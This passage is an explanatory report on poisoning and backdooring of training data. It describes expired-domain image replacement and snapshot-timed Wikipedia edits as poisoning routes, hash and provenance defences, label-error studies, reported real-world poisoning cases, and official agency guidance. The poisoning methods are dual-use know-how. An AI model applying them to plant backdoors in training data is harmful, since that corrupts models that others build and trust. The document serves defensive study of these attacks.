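| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 61% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 37% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 82% |

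The buyable shares are minimums, so the true chances may be lower. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be exposed too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

Control of so few images can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker in these tests controls the pictures but not the captions, so a replaced picture may no longer match its caption. Such poison would resemble a wrong label more than a feature-only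 attack, and people and CLIP are fairly good at spotting wrong labels.

To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. (They returned an error message instead of a picture.)

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, namely domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M after checking a few thousand domains. These results are reassuring about crude replacements up to 2022, but less so about subtle ones, because the LAION-400M search compared images by their CLIP features, which a faint alteration might barely change.

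### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the dataset's maintainer publish a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The download program recomputes each image's hash and discards the image if the result doesn't match the published one.

By the time of their revised paper, six of the ten datasets had published such hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset included a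 check.

Checking hashes throws away a lot of good data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or compression. The check has a false positive rate of about 62% and misses no replaced image. A defender who needs a base set of 1,000 still has more than enough images to choose from, and can be confident that nobody has replaced any of them since the maintainer computed the hashes.

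COYO-700M instead uses perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. This lets the dataset keep more of its images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

### Edits to Wikipedia

Datasets built from Wikipedia normally use its official snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict roughly when each article would be copied into a snapshot. A malicious edit made shortly before then could therefore remain in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live site.

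Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but estimated from past records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures assume the attacker faces no other obstacles, and the researchers expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attack well below them. Later official guidance repeats the 6.5% figure without this caveat.

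Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, because editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. Holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would work even better against obvious vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots. Wikipedia publishes its edit history, so anyone picking reference articles could apply a similar defence themselves by leaving out those with an edit that somebody reversed soon after the snapshot.

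### Mistakes in benchmark test sets

Data can also be wrong without an attacker. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They focused on test sets, which researchers usually treat as correct, so a defender might use one as a base set.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a model and had it predict labels for examples it had not trained on. They then used a method called confident learning to estimate from these predictions how often each class is mistaken for each other class, and to flag the examples whose labels looked least plausible. Five crowd workers examined each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they examined only a random sample of the flagged examples. An example counted as an error if fewer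 than three of the five workers agreed with its label.

About half the flagged examples were errors. Error rates averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of drawings. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet.

These are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts found something wrong with 16% of the unflagged images, which suggests that the true ImageNet rate is closer to 20%. However, in more than half of those cases both the given label and an alternative were appropriate, as when a picture shows two objects. The alternative label was clearly the right one for only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

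A random sample of 1,000 ImageNet test images would include at least 58 with label problems. These accidental errors don't share a trigger, so they wouldn't reinforce a backdoor. That makes them a poor comparison for the poisoned images that ruined the repair method I-BAU, even though there are seven times as many of them. They matter more to a method such as MW-Net, which uses its base set to determine which labels are reliable.

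Real mistakes are also partly systematic. People confuse a tiger with a cheetah more often than with a CD player, and models can learn such patterns. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on the mislabelled images that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The rankings on the whole test set hardly changed, because these images were a small part of it. Still, experiments that flip labels at random probably understate the harm that real mistakes can do in a base set, because real mistakes cancel out less than random ones.

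In the study of 48 annotators, participants wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If about 0.54% of those images had wrong labels, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, label errors would explain only about one in 17 of these false alarms.

A low rate of label errors is not evidence that a dataset is free of poison. Poison that changes only the features has correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues' method for finding label errors also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and backdoors with switched labels violate that assumption.

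### Confirmed attacks, allegations and demonstrations

NIST lists three documented cases of real-world poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted slightly different versions of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, to make the service misclassify that family of malware.

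All three systems kept learning from whatever users sent them, so the attackers did not need access to a stored dataset. NIST doesn't describe any of the three attacks as a planted backdoor. These cases show that people try to poison real systems, but they give little evidence of how often a purchased or downloaded dataset contains poison.

Stronger claims come with less detail. In guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) writes that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It adds that research from 2025 found several victim organisations, but it names neither them nor the attackers.

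The joint reporting is probably *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *AI Data Security* says that malicious actors use data poisoning and calls the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks "viable threats", but it does not describe a particular case. Readers therefore can't tell whether the alleged attacks involved backdoors, vandalism or something else, so the claim is best treated as an allegation.

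The expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks are demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible and, in private, that replaced images could change a model, but they did not poison any public data. Souly and colleagues also demonstrated their language-model backdoors using training data they controlled from the start.

### What official guidance can and can't guarantee

The agencies mostly recommend ways to show where data came from and whether they have changed. The table sets out what each measure establishes.

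| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nobody has changed the file since someone computed the hash | Whether the file was clean at that point |
| Digital signature | Who approved this version | Whether that person was honest or checked it properly |
| Provenance record | Where the data came from and who changed them | Whether the original source was already poisoned |
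| Supplier's certificate | The supplier knows of no compromised data | Poison that the supplier has not found |
| Agreement between many websites | One website did not invent the example | An attacker who controls many sites |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre states the main limitation of hashes and signatures, which is that they verify data against their source and can't reveal changes made before publication. If a labelling firm's employee adds a trigger and the firm then signs the dataset, every later signature check will succeed. For data written by a model, a hash likewise shows only that the text hasn't changed since the model produced it.

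The NSA recommends that the original author sign a dataset and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. A protected log should record every change, and a developer should stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These precautions work well against someone who tampers with data after delivery. NIST describes poison forensics, which is used after an attack to trace a model's bad behaviour to the training examples responsible. A good log would then show who supplied them.

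Pages collected straight from the web have no trusted original to compare them with. The NSA suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder, though it would also remove a lot of rare but harmless material. The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

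The experiments cast doubt on some of the advice. NSA recommends adding more clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but extra clean text did not protect larger models in the tests by Souly and colleagues, and clean data sometimes made the poison more effective in those by Clarke and colleagues. NSA also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually mean that its input data have drifted, while sudden ones are more likely to mean an attack, but a well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change.

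The Australian guidance comes closest to addressing the problem of impure base sets. It recommends comparing a model's live results with a standard or historical dataset, and warns that the comparison would be invalid if these reference data were "also poisoned or otherwise compromised". It tells organisations to take adequate steps to ensure that the reference data are intact, but doesn't explain how to confirm that they were clean to begin with.

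### Collecting a trusted set

A data buyer who wants a base set could make one, often at low cost. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent 67 seconds on each image, and at least two people saw each one. At that rate, having two people label each of 1,000 images would take about 37 hours of work, plus the time to take the photographs. For street signs or household objects, that would cost little compared with training a large model.

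Han and colleagues argue that gathering hundreds or thousands of verified examples is often impractical. Their argument is good for suspect data, where an inspector has to look for triggers that may be invisible. It is much weaker for pictures that the buyer's own staff took, because nobody outside the organisation has touched them. The staff only have to label them correctly and keep the files secure. Pictures that the staff download from the web don't have this advantage.

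The cost rises quickly in other cases:

- Specialist labels need specialists. An ordinary employee can't say whether a medical scan shows a rare disease, and the expert labels may be the main thing the buyer is paying for.
- Rare classes take a long time to find. If one example in 1,000 belongs to a class, the buyer has to go through about 30,000 to find 30 of them.
- A large number of classes multiplies the work. Thirty images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 1,100 hours to label at the experts' pace. The experts also had to look up unfamiliar classes, and at first disagreed about 23% of the images.
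- A single supplier may control the only source, such as records from its own machines. Data from elsewhere would look different, and backdoor removal works much less well with a base set that doesn't resemble the training data.

Some defences also need more than a small set. Han and colleagues report that the De-Pois detector's accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as its reference set shrinks from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, those percentages correspond to 10,000 and 250 verified images.

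### Sifting, auditing or testing what the supplier delivers

When collecting a base set is too expensive, the buyer can sift one from the purchased data. The selected examples resemble the rest because they come from the same data, and Meta-Sift needs less than ten minutes of computing for a dataset like CIFAR-10. However, the selected set may still contain poison. Meta-Sift selected none in its own paper's main tests but a great deal in some of the tests by Zhang and colleagues. All of these tests used images, so a buyer of text or medical records would have little evidence of how well the method would work on their data.

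Provenance can make sifting easier. The buyer could sift only files that still match hashes from several years ago, or only examples that two suppliers obtained independently. The second approach requires asking where each supplier got its data, because two vendors that collected the same web pages would also have collected any poison in them.

Auditing a random sample is a good way to catch careless labelling but a poor way to catch rare poison. In 1,000 examples with an error rate of 3.3%, a competent checker would expect to find about 33 wrong labels. If an attacker controls 0.01% of the data, however, 1,000 random examples have a 90% chance of containing no poison, and by the rule of three a clean audit of that size can't rule out contamination below about 0.3%. The audited examples can still serve as a base set.

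Testing the trained model can detect harm wherever in the supply chain the poison entered, including the buyer's own storage. But accuracy tests won't reveal a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any differences in their outputs. It would make sense to divide the data by supplier, because a random division could put some of the poison in every part, and all the models might then learn the same backdoor and produce matching outputs.

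Training several models is expensive, and a buyer who tests only at the end has already paid for it. If the tests find a backdoor, the buyer still has to find a base set, because repair methods such as Neural Cleanse and I-BAU need clean examples.
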